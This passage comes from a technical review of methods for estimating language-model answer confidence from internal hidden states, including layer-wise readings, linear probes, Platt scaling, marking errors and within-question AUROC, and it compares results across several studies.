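Zhou and colleagues call these methods training-free because they fit no new weights to the hidden states. Choosing the layers still requires labelled answers, and LACE needs labelled answers in every language. The researchers chose the layers on a validation set and computed these results on separate questions, so choosing the layers did not inflate the results.

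For LLaMA3, using earlier layers also raises AUROC, so it does more than rescale the confidence. For Aya, AUROC hardly changes, and recalibrating the last layer gives a lower ECE than any of the three layer methods does without recalibration. Recalibrated LACE has the lowest ECE, but the comparison is uneven because LACE gets a separate correction for each language, while the last layer gets one correction for all of them. A fairer test would recalibrate the last layer by language too.

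Saturation can't explain the LLaMA3 result, because outside English that model was underconfident at the last layer. The format of the reply may be part of the reason. LLaMA3 answered only 23.1% of the Chinese questions correctly, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four letters. In an earlier anonymous draft of the study, also called *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), taking the top answer at layer 29 raised this to 47.8%, while accuracy in English stayed at about 60%. For Chinese questions, the last layer may have given high probability to tokens other than the option letters, which would lower both the letter probabilities and the measured accuracy. However, Zhou and colleagues report that their findings hold under two other scoring methods, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

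Their results on MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, show why the layer should be chosen on separate data. When they picked the best layer for each language on the same problems they used for scoring, one measure's ECE in Bengali fell from 0.660 to 0.016. In a stricter test, they picked one layer for all languages on separate problems and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The average ECE then fell from 0.384 to 0.251 outside English but rose from 0.148 to 0.176 in English.

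### Averaging a self-assessment over layers

The same technique can read a model's assessment of its own answer. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, call their version EAGLE. It has five steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A second prompt shows the model its answer and asks how likely it is to be correct, from 0 to 9.
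3. At the position where the model would write the digit, the program applies the output matrix to the hidden states of the last k layers.
4. It averages the resulting scores over these layers and uses softmax to turn the scores of the ten digits into probabilities.
5. It multiplies each digit by its probability and adds up the results.

For example, if the digits 6 and 8 each had a probability of 50%, the result would be 7, or 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking only the most probable digit would give 6 or 8 instead.

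EAGLE does not train a classifier, but Xiao and colleagues tuned its settings on labelled questions. For MMLU they used the official validation set, which is separate from the test set. They compared EAGLE with four other methods: semantic entropy (how widely sampled answers differ in meaning), agreement among samples, P(True), and a weighted probability of the answer's text.

| Model | Lowest ECE among the other methods | EAGLE ECE | EAGLE AUROC |
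|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 0.051 | 0.004 | 0.55 |
| Llama3 70B | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.181 | 0.168 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.181 | 0.157 | 0.57 |

EAGLE had the lowest ECE for all four models. Its most impressive ECE was for Llama3 8B, but its confidence for that model barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55.

The comparison omits ordinary option probabilities. In Zhou and colleagues' English test, LLaMA3's option probabilities had a higher ECE (0.046) but an AUROC of 0.80. This is only a rough comparison because the prompts and questions were different, but it gives no reason to prefer EAGLE for multiple-choice questions.

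The benefit of averaging is clearer on open questions. On TriviaQA, the ECE for Llama3 8B was 0.188 with the whole distribution of digits at the last layer, and 0.017 with scores averaged over several layers. Of the layer ranges tested on GSM8K, the last few layers worked best, so EAGLE doesn't show that the middle of the network is better calibrated than the end.

### What the layers add when both readings get labels

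Subramani and colleagues made a fairer comparison when testing their ACUTE method, because they also recalibrated the output probabilities on labelled answers. They tested six post-trained models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters on MMLU, with five solved examples in each prompt. For each subject, they trained on 50, 100 or 200 questions and evaluated on the rest.

ACUTE trains a random forest to predict whether the model's answer is right, instead of applying the output matrix to earlier layers. A random forest is a classifier that averages many decision trees. Its inputs here are the hidden state at one layer and the raw output probability. Two other versions combine all the layers. One measures how similar each layer's state is to the last layer's, and the other compresses each state to 10 or 20 numbers. The table gives averages over the six models. EURO scores the decisions a user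 would make with the confidence values, and higher is better.

| Reading | Smoothed ECE | Area under EURO curve |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output probability | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Output probability, recalibrated | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| ACUTE, best layer in the first third | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| ACUTE, best layer in the middle third | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| ACUTE, best layer in the last third | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| ACUTE, similarity to the last layer | 0.09 | 0.81 |
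| ACUTE, 10 numbers from every layer | 0.08 | 0.82 |

When both methods used labels, reading from the hidden states improved the EURO score but not the calibration error. These results are averages over separate MMLU subjects. Each subject has so few questions that sampling noise may account for much of the remaining calibration error of 0.07 and could hide a real difference between the methods.

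Subramani and colleagues describe only training and evaluation sets for MMLU, with no separate set for choosing a layer. They probably used the evaluation results to pick the best layer in each third of the layers, which would favour ACUTE. The effect is likely to be small because performance was nearly flat over the last 35% of the layers, and the version that used 10 numbers from every layer, which required no choice of layer, still scored 0.82.

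### Following the path through the layers

A language model can assign the same probability to an answer letter on two questions after different computations. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) measure the computation that leads to the answer. At the last token of the prompt, they record the vector that each layer's feed-forward network adds to the hidden state, and they describe these vectors with eleven measures per layer, two of which are numerically identical.

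One of the measures, cumulative coherence, divides the distance from start to finish by the length of the path. For example, additions of (3, 0) and (0, 4) make a path of length 7 that ends at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the start, so coherence is 5/7, or 0.71. A third addition of (0, −4) would undo the second, reducing the distance to 3 and lengthening the path to 11, so coherence would fall to 3/11, or 0.27. Other measures compare the direction of each addition with the previous one or with the end of the path.

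A logistic regression turns the measures into a probability that the answer is wrong. Its inputs also include each measure multiplied by the highest option probability. The method starts with measures from all layers instead of choosing one layer, and a penalty on the weights removes most of the measures that don't help.

Eusebi and colleagues tested nine post-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of 10,000 four-option questions. They trained a separate probe for each model and dataset, using 65% of the questions for training, 15% for choosing the strength of the penalty and 20% for the final test. Each probe therefore needed 8,000 labelled answers, and they did not use the test questions to choose any settings.

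They reported AURC instead of ECE. To compute it, they ranked the answers by confidence and calculated the error rate among the top answer, the top two, and so on up to the full set. AURC is the average of these error rates, so lower is better. The table shows AURC, multiplied by 100, for six of the nine models on MMLU.

| Model | Option probability | Trajectory probe | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
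| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.51 | 28.68 | 21.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.47 | 22.65 | 3.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.60 | 14.86 | 8.74 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 11.63 | 11.83 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.09 | 10.86 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.25 | 5.29 | 1.96 |

The probe improved AURC in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset. It also separated right from wrong answers better among answers with similar option probabilities, so the path contains information that the final probability lacks. The explanations of individual errors are less well supported. The paper attributes errors of Qwen2.5 14B on a document-summarization dataset to early commitment, yet the probe's weights link early alignment with the end of the path to right answers. Preliminary tests on datasets left out of training showed gains in only some cases.

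The gains were largest where the option probabilities had the worst AURC, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This correlation is partly arithmetic, since an AURC of 1.5 can't improve by more than 1.5. AURC depends on accuracy and on the ranking of answers, not on calibration, so the correlation doesn't establish Eusebi and colleagues' claim that the gains grow with the baseline's miscalibration.

The trajectory probe adds little when a model's option probabilities are already calibrated and rank its answers well. It may even do slightly worse, as it did for DeepSeek 67B on MMLU. The probe may still help a model with low ECE, because calibrated probabilities can rank answers poorly.

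The probe could also worsen calibration in such a model. Its training gives right and wrong answers equal total weight, so a probe with no useful information would output a 50% chance of error even if only 20% of answers are wrong. Its output needs recalibration before it can be read as a probability.

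## The case that labels and measurement choices explain the gap

Most probes are logistic regressions that give every labelled answer the same weight. Fitting one forces its average confidence to equal the model's accuracy on the training answers, whatever the hidden states contain. Stated confidence and option probabilities get no such correction unless researchers add it. On the sceptical view, a probe's low ECE may therefore be due more to its training labels than to the model.

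### What fitting a logistic probe guarantees

Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p = σ(w·h + b) be the probe's confidence. Fitting minimises the log loss, which is the cross-entropy of next-token training applied to right and wrong:

loss = −Σ [y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

When b changes slightly, p changes at the rate p(1 − p). The slope of one answer's loss with respect to b is therefore −y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p, which simplifies to p − y. At the minimum the slopes of all the answers add up to zero:

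Σ (p − y) = 0

If 700 of 1,000 training answers are right, the probe's confidence values must add up to 700, so its mean confidence is exactly 70%.

Each weight has a similar condition, which for entry j of the hidden state is Σ (p − y) × h_j = 0. If one entry were 1 on law questions and 0 on all others, the probe's mean confidence on law questions would also have to equal its accuracy there. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, which loosens these conditions. The condition for b still holds exactly as long as the penalty excludes b.

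ECE can be above zero even when mean confidence equals accuracy, because errors in different bins can cancel in the average. Suppose half the training answers get 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, while the other half get 50% confidence and are right 60% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, but the ECE is 0.10. The conditions on the weights rule this case out, because shrinking all the weights a little would lower the loss. Only less regular errors can remain, such as overconfidence at both ends of the scale with underconfidence in the middle.

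A probe can meet these conditions without learning anything about individual answers. If the hidden states were useless, fitting would set every weight to zero and b to ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847, and the probe would output 70% for every question. Its ECE would be 0, while a model that always outputs 95% confidence would have an ECE of 0.25 on the same answers. The probe would keep this advantage on new questions that the model also answers with 70% accuracy.

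Low ECE on questions like those in training is therefore weak evidence about the hidden states. Xi and colleagues' result on EntityQuestions is much stronger evidence, because accuracy there was far lower than in training.

The guarantee also covers only the training answers. A hidden state may have 4,096 entries, and a linear probe trained on only 1,000 labelled answers can usually separate the right from the wrong ones perfectly. The training loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, and every confidence value approaches 0 or 1. The probe looks perfect on its training data but is badly overconfident on new answers, so researchers penalise large weights and choose the size of the penalty using separate questions.

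### Giving the output the same labels

A fair comparison lets the output learn from the same labelled answers. One common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and c, to a raw confidence score s:

p = σ(a × s + c)

Platt scaling uses the same log loss as a logistic probe, so at the minimum Σ (p − y) = 0 and Σ (p − y) × s = 0. A logistic probe trained without a penalty already meets both conditions on its training answers, with w·h in place of s. Training the probe therefore already includes this recalibration, and applying Platt scaling on the same answers would return a = 1 and c = 0 and change nothing.

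Shi and colleagues compared six confidence signals for Qwen3.5-9B before and after Platt scaling. Two were probes, a linear one and a small neural network with two hidden layers. The other four came from the output: answer frequency, stated confidence, the entropy of the sampled answers, and a score labelled "computed confidence".

| Signal | ECE, raw | ECE, scaled | Brier score, raw | Brier score, scaled |
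|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Answer frequency | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |
| Entropy | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |

Before scaling, the neural-network probe had the lowest ECE, though answer frequency was only 0.005 higher. Stated confidence had a much higher ECE than either probe. After scaling, all four output signals had a lower ECE than both probes. Entropy improved most because its raw value measures uncertainty rather than confidence, and Platt scaling can reverse it with a negative coefficient a.

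The probes had raw ECEs above 0.12 even though they were trained on labels, so the correction built into that training did not fully carry over to the test questions. The linear probe still had the best Brier score after scaling, 0.184 against 0.187 for computed confidence. Its ECE was worse, so this small advantage must come from separating right answers from wrong ones slightly better.

The low ECEs after scaling also call for some caution because they all pool several datasets. Suppose a signal gives 70% to every answer in two equally large tests, and the model is right on 90% of one and 50% of the other. The pooled ECE is zero, but the ECE within each test is 0.20. Shi and colleagues found this pattern in the output signals of three commercial models. Scaling lowered the pooled ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within single datasets, which is the error a user asking one kind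 of question would see, stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. They conclude that pooled ECE after Platt scaling mostly measures how well the scaling fits.

The table supports a limited version of the sceptical view. Much of the difference in raw ECE between probes and outputs disappears when both get labels, but these pooled figures don't show that the output signals are better calibrated on any particular kind of question.

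A probe can also learn more from labels than the right scale, as Liu and colleagues found when a model fine-tuned on labelled answers became more accurate than the probe on two of three datasets. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it can't learn which subjects a model does poorly on, as a probe with thousands of weights can. Giving both methods the same labels therefore does not make them equally flexible.

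### How marking errors favour a probe

A probe also learns the mistakes in its labels. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and states 70% confidence, but the marking program rejects some right answers because of their wording, so measured accuracy is 60%. The stated confidence then looks 10 points too high. A probe trained on the same marks learns to report about 60% and looks calibrated, although its confidence is too low.

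Experiments by Kim and Kang, who compared stated confidence with the probability of the answer's tokens, show the size of such effects. Their usual rule accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer or was contained in one. Requiring an exact match lowered average accuracy on three datasets from 49% to 39%. When they read the token probability after a bare question, the stricter rule shifted the gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between the two signals by 0.181 on average, always in favour of the token probability. The token probability was mostly below accuracy and the stated confidence above it, so lower measured accuracy was closer to the token probability and further from the stated confidence.

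Multiple-choice tests largely avoid this problem because a program only has to compare letters, although some answer keys contain errors. Other settings can also distort the marks. For instance, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) counts an open answer as wrong when it contains an identifier missing from a fixed catalogue, which tests whether the identifier exists, not whether it fits the question.

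A limit on the length of replies can have a similar effect. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) rechecked an earlier test on GSM8K maths problems. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the parseable answers were correct. Many answers in the original test had therefore been labelled wrong because the model ran out of space, and a probe trained on those labels could score well by predicting which solutions would be long.

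The earlier test had another fault. To keep the probe from seeing the correct number, it cut each solution off where that number first appeared, or at the final-answer line if that came first. Where it cut depended on the reference answer, which also determined the label, so the length of the remaining text could reveal whether the solution's answer was right.

### The same answer after different text

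The prompt matters even when every label is right, because a token's probability depends on all the text before it. To separate this effect from changes in the answers, Kim and Kang kept the answers and the model's stated confidence in each one fixed. They changed only the text before each answer when they measured its token probability.

They tested five post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects, for a total of 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each. In the main experiment, the models answered in free text without seeing answer options, even on SciQ and MMLU. The token score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which keeps long answers from getting low scores just because they are long.

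They placed the answer after prompts ranging from the bare question to the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that the guess was correct.

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average ECE is almost the same in both rows, but for opposite reasons. The token score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. A very low score is better calibrated when the model is usually wrong, and a high score when it is usually right, so the better context depends on accuracy. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50% and in none of the settings with accuracy below 50%.

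Within single settings, the gap in ECE between stated confidence and the token score changed by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average gap of 0.304 after the bare question. In eight settings, the better of the two signals switched, counting only cases where the gap's confidence interval excluded zero both before and after the change.

The ranking of the answers also changed, which a change of scale can't cause. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, well above the token score after the bare question but below the token score after the original prompt.

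Most of the improvement in ranking came from telling the model to write only a short guess. This instruction raised the AUROC of the token score from 0.549 to 0.722, with the marker "Answer:" in the same place. Adding a request for a probability hardly changed the ranking but did change the level of the token score. Two researchers whose prompts don't ask for confidence can therefore still reach different conclusions about which signal is better.

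Choosing the right prompt is still necessary with recalibration. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction in one context and applied it in the other, the Brier score was worse in all 20 settings than with a correction fitted in the right context. With isotonic regression, the average loss was 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other. By comparison, replacing ten-bin ECE with other estimators changed the gap by at most 0.027 on average.

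The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. Both prompts gave the model four options and told it to reply with a letter, so they lacked the contrast that had mattered most in free text. They differed in whether they also asked for a probability. Switching prompts changed the gap in ECE by 0.071 on average, but most of that came from Qwen3.5-9B, whose gap changed by 0.148 on MMLU and 0.343 on SciQ. Without that model, the average was 0.027. Switching prompts never changed which signal had the higher AUROC.

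Stated confidence also varied with an answer's wording. On TriviaQA, it was 11.4 points higher for the reference form of a right answer than for another accepted form of the same answer. Across all the datasets, it was only 5.6 points higher for a right answer than for a plausible wrong one. When a model assesses answers supplied to it, its stated confidence may therefore reflect their wording more than their correctness.

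Kim and Kang did not test probes, so their results do not show how much a probe's advantage depends on the prompt. They do give a reason to take both the probe's reading and the token probabilities from the run that produced the answer. If a study reads token probabilities after a bare question, while the probe reads hidden states from the original conversation, the probe may look better at ranking only because it had the better prompt.

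Hidden states also depend on the preceding text, so a probe's output may shift when the prompt changes. A direct test would hold the answer fixed, change the text before it, and compare the probe's output with the token probability each time. The choice of context for reading token probabilities cannot explain the large gaps between probes and stated confidence, because those comparisons don't use token probabilities.

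### What hidden states add to the visible output

Even comparisons that use the same labels and prompt usually compare a probe with one output signal at a time. A user has several at once, including the answer, its wording, the probabilities and the agreement among samples. Li and colleagues asked how much hidden states add when a classifier already uses all of these.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,750 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Their baseline had five parts:

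- the letter the model chose
- surface features, such as the length of the chosen option compared with the others
- the text of the chosen option
- the probabilities of the letters, and the agreement among repeated samples
- the question and all its options

A logistic regression turned each part into a score for how likely the answer was to be wrong, and another combined the five scores. The researchers then added a sixth score from a probe on the hidden state at the answer letter, about 70% of the way through the layers. They kept everything else the same, including the labels and the train-test split, so the change in AUROC measures what the hidden state contributes.

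They repeated the experiment on an open recall task. The model had to supply the identifier of an attack technique or a software weakness, and a program checked whether that identifier existed.

| Task and model | AUROC, output only | AUROC, hidden state only | AUROC, both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
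| Multiple choice, Llama, with its full reply | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |
| Open recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |

The confidence interval excluded zero for every gain in the table. But the probe's own AUROC is a poor guide to how much the probe adds. Its AUROC was highest on open recall, where the probe added least because the output already contained almost all the relevant information. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, since a classifier can learn which identifiers exist.

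The baseline left little room for improvement on open recall, so the tiny gains there are weaker evidence against using the hidden state than they look. Qwen's baseline was 0.011 short of a perfect AUROC, and the hidden state closed about 14% of that distance. It also closed about 14% for Llama. On multiple choice, it closed 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama. As a share of the possible improvement, the gains on the two tasks differ much less.

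The third row of the table supports the sceptical view more directly. Llama's replies often included an explanation, which the original baseline had left out. Adding the full reply to the baseline reduced the hidden state's gain from 0.060 to 0.039, so about a third of the apparent contribution had been available in the visible text. Qwen usually wrote only a letter, and its gain hardly changed. Removing the probabilities and the agreement among samples made the hidden state seem to add more, but it made the combined classifier worse.

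The baseline only counts words and short strings of characters, so it can't capture an argument in the model's explanation. A stronger baseline might reduce the remaining gain further. The estimated gain also depends on the choice of probe. When Li and colleagues replaced the linear probe for Qwen with a small neural network, the gain on multiple choice fell to 0.005, with an interval that included zero.

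Their experiments measure only ranking, so they don't show whether adding the hidden state would lower ECE.

### Predicting correctness from text alone

A language model trained to judge answers from their text works far better than word counts. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether another model's reply was correct, given the question, the reply and that model's name. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "yes". It has no access to the other model's hidden states.

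Their main version learned from the MMLU answers of eight models, with roughly 10,000 labelled answers from each. They then tested it on two models whose answers it had never seen:

| Model being judged | ECE, judging itself with P(True) | ECE, text reader | AUROC, judging itself with P(True) | AUROC, text reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.074 | 0.029 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

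These ECEs are as low as those of good probes on MMLU, although the models and questions differ too much for a close comparison. An estimate can therefore be well calibrated without access to the hidden states of the model that answered. The text reader outperformed P(True) from Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size, but part of the difference in ECE comes from training, because P(True) used no labels.

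A separate experiment tested whether a model has an advantage in judging its own correctness. The researchers trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer an MMLU question correctly. Llama's predictions were right in 77.6% of cases and Qwen's in 78.2%. When the answers were included, Qwen judged those of both models more accurately than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

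These results are evidence against the idea that information about whether a model's answer is correct is mostly available only from inside the model, but they do not show that its hidden states lack a good estimate of correctness. A text reader can work out the right answer itself and compare it with the model's answer, which a linear probe cannot do unless the judged model has already computed something useful. For the main text reader, seeing the letter that a model had chosen raised accuracy by 7 points over seeing only the question, and seeing the wording of the full reply raised it further. The main comparisons include no linear probe on frozen hidden states, so they do not settle whether a probe or a text reader would be better calibrated on the same answers.

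The text reader transferred less well to a new dataset than to new models. When trained on MMLU and tested on TriviaQA, it had an ECE of 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a reader trained on TriviaQA. Both had the same AUROC, about 0.90, so the MMLU-trained reader distinguished correct from incorrect answers equally well, but its probabilities were less accurate. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031. The probe of Xi and colleagues stayed calibrated on EntityQuestions without recalibration, which suggests a possible advantage for hidden states, but the two experiments used different models and different dataset shifts.

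Shi and colleagues made a text reader by adding a small set of trainable weights to Qwen3.5-9B and training it to judge its own replies, including the reasoning. With only 348 labelled answers for training, it reached an ECE of 0.093 on 536 test answers, compared with 0.181 for agreement among five samples. Its AUROC within single datasets was 0.73, but this fell to 0.59, close to chance, without the reasoning in its input. Much of the information it used was therefore visible in the reasoning text.

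### The reply in favour of probes

Defenders of probes can accept most of this evidence and still argue that hidden states help. Hidden states improved the ranking over a strong baseline in all four of Li and colleagues' main comparisons, if only slightly. The label argument is also weakest where questions differ from those in training, as in the three new datasets on which Xi and colleagues' probe beat recalibrated stated confidence.

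A probe also takes very little compute. Once the model has computed a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a linear probe needs only 4,096 multiplications and a sum. Measuring agreement among five samples requires generating five complete answers. The text reader of Xiao and colleagues took only about an eighth of a second per answer, but it requires running another model with 8 billion parameters.

A probe can predict whether a model's answer will be right before the model has stated it. Kirin tested this with artificial logic questions on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from replies that had not yet stated an answer, and predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. The probabilities of the tokens written so far gave 0.515, barely better than chance.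 A program could use the probe to stop an unpromising attempt early, whereas answer frequency can be measured only after several attempts are complete.

The generated text also carried this early signal, since a fine-tuned language model given the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. After several complete attempts, adding the early probe to a baseline that included agreement among those attempts did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold. In this experiment, the probe's advantage over the fine-tuned model was that it needed less extra computation, because the answering model had to compute the hidden states anyway to write the tokens.

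## Whether a probe reads the answer's correctness or the question's difficulty

A language model that answers the same question several times may be right in some runs and wrong in others. A probe that accurately predicts how often the model gets each question right can be well calibrated on these answers without separating the right ones from the wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It names the capital of Australia correctly in nine runs and the capital of Tanzania correctly in two. A probe gives every answer about Australia a confidence of 0.9 and every answer about Tanzania 0.2. Each value matches the model's accuracy on that question, so the ECE is 0. Yet the one wrong answer about Australia gets the same confidence as the nine right ones.

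The ordinary AUROC does not show this. The 11 right and 9 wrong answers form 99 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 72 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the other 25 are tied. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is (72 + 12.5) / 99, or about 0.85, which looks good.

Within-question AUROC compares right and wrong answers only when they answer the same question. In the example, every such pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute no pairs.

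The ordinary measure pools all answers, so nearly all of its pairs come from different questions, and this hides the difference. With 500 questions of each kind and ten answers per question, there would be 24.75 million pairs, but only 12,500 of them, about one in 2,000, would come from the same question. A standard multiple-choice test takes one answer per question, so it has no same-question pairs, and its AUROC cannot show which kind of information a probe uses.

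A probe that reads only a question's difficulty is useful for deciding whether to trust an answer, but not for choosing between answers to the same question. Applied to each of four options, it gives them all the same value, which becomes 25% each when the values are rescaled to sum to 100%. The claim that hidden states contain correct answers missing from the generated text therefore needs evidence from different answers to the same question.

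### Ranking answers to the same question

Xi and colleagues ran this test on the probe whose ECE on factual questions was far lower than that of stated confidence. They kept only the questions whose ten sampled answers included both right and wrong ones, which left 266 of 1,000 on TriviaQA. In a second test, they sampled 32 answers per question and chose the one with the highest probe value. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

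| Dataset | Probe AUROC, all answers | Probe AUROC, within question | Answer frequency AUROC, within question | Accuracy, highest probe value | Accuracy, majority vote | Right answer among the 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
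| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |

Over all four datasets, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Both are clearly above chance, so the probe picks up something about the individual answer. But answer frequency, which needs no hidden states, reached 0.637 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral. When used to choose answers, the probe did about as well as majority voting, winning three of the eight comparisons across the two models, and both methods passed over many correct answers.

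Most of the probe's high overall AUROC must therefore come from differences between questions. On TriviaQA training questions, Qwen's average probe value for a question correlated at 0.87 with the share of right answers to that question.

Even as a measure of difficulty, the probe is incomplete. Xi and colleagues grouped their MMLU questions by whether Qwen's usual answer changed across the four orderings of the options.

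| Qwen's usual answer on MMLU | Accuracy | Mean probe confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same right answer in all four orders | 98.7% | 0.91 |
| Changes with the order | 42.0% | 0.57 |
| Same wrong answer in all four orders | 4.4% | 0.67 |

The probe was more confident in consistently wrong answers than in answers that changed with the order, even though the answers that changed were right nearly ten times as often. Its ECE on MMLU was still only 0.030, because other answers with similar confidence were right often enough to balance the errors. This suggests that the probe partly measures how settled the model's answer is. A settled answer is usually right, but it can also reflect a consistent misconception.

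### Evidence for a signal about the answer

Xi and colleagues' probe reads the hidden state just before the answer. A state taken on the answer itself might contain more information about the answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared the two positions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, both now old models. For the post-trained Mistral, the probe's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the last token of the answer. On short maths problems, it rose from 0.72 to 0.92.

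These figures pool answers to different questions, so they do not separate the answer's correctness from the question's difficulty. Seeing the answer may also help a probe judge how hard the question was. In a stricter test from the same study, the probe chose among 30 sampled answers to each question. The test used TriviaQA, the maths problems and Winobias, a set of sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, often against a gender stereotype.

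| Model | TriviaQA: majority | TriviaQA: probe | Maths: majority | Maths: probe | Winobias: majority | Winobias: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 65% | 62% | 49% | 60% | 62% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 68% | 68% | 62% | 70% | 66% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 67% | 71% | 57% | 70% | 77% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 71% | 73% | 91% | 91% | 76% | 83% |

On TriviaQA, the probe was between three points worse and four points better than majority voting, which agrees well with the later results of Xi and colleagues. The probe did much better than majority voting on most of the maths and Winobias comparisons. A probe that read only difficulty could not have produced those gains.

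Some of the clearest cases are questions on which the model usually repeats one wrong answer but occasionally gives the right one. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the post-trained Mistral answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once, but the probe chose Blaenavon. On TriviaQA questions of this type, the probe chose the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice among the samples and, by definition, zero for majority voting. On questions that the model usually got right, however, the probe did worse than majority voting (89% against 99%), so its overall advantage was small.

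Orgad and colleagues interpret these results as a disconnect between what the model encodes and what it writes. That is plausible for individual questions like the one about Wales. But they trained a separate probe for each task, and each probe may have learned from the labels what right answers to its task tend to look like. Winobias sentences follow a few templates, which would make such patterns easier to learn.

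*Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2027) also separates the two sources of information, in diffusion language models. These models start with a fully hidden answer and reveal its words over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. When letters in GSM8K maths problems were swapped to imitate typing errors, LLaDA 8B's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. The AUROC of this confidence dropped from 0.666 to 0.575.

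They then fitted a logistic probe to 200 labelled examples and tested it on 400 others. With hidden states from the prompt alone, the probe's AUROC was 0.647, and adding the answer's states raised it to 0.720. The prompt alone therefore accounted for about two thirds of the combined probe's improvement over chance. These two figures are best compared only with each other, since the main held-out result for the probe on answer states was 0.665.

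Neither figure is a within-question AUROC, so the gain of 0.073 could also reflect a better estimate of difficulty. Conversely, the "prompt-only" states may reflect more than the question, because prompt positions in a diffusion model can receive information from the answer.

Yadav and colleagues also tested a probe that detects whether the prompt contains typing errors. Used as a confidence score, it had the best calibration of the methods in their main comparison but ranked answers near chance. They explain that a score for the whole question is nearly the same for every possible answer, so it cannot reorder them. This is true within a question, but their AUROC compares answers across questions, where a good measure of difficulty would have helped. A more likely reason is that all the prompts in this test contained errors, so the detector had little to distinguish.

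Repeated sampling ranked answers better than the hidden states did. One extra sample gave an AUROC of 0.711 and ten gave 0.842. Averaging the probe's score with a single extra sample raised the AUROC from 0.711 to 0.754, so the hidden states still helped when compute was limited.

### Probes on new kinds of question

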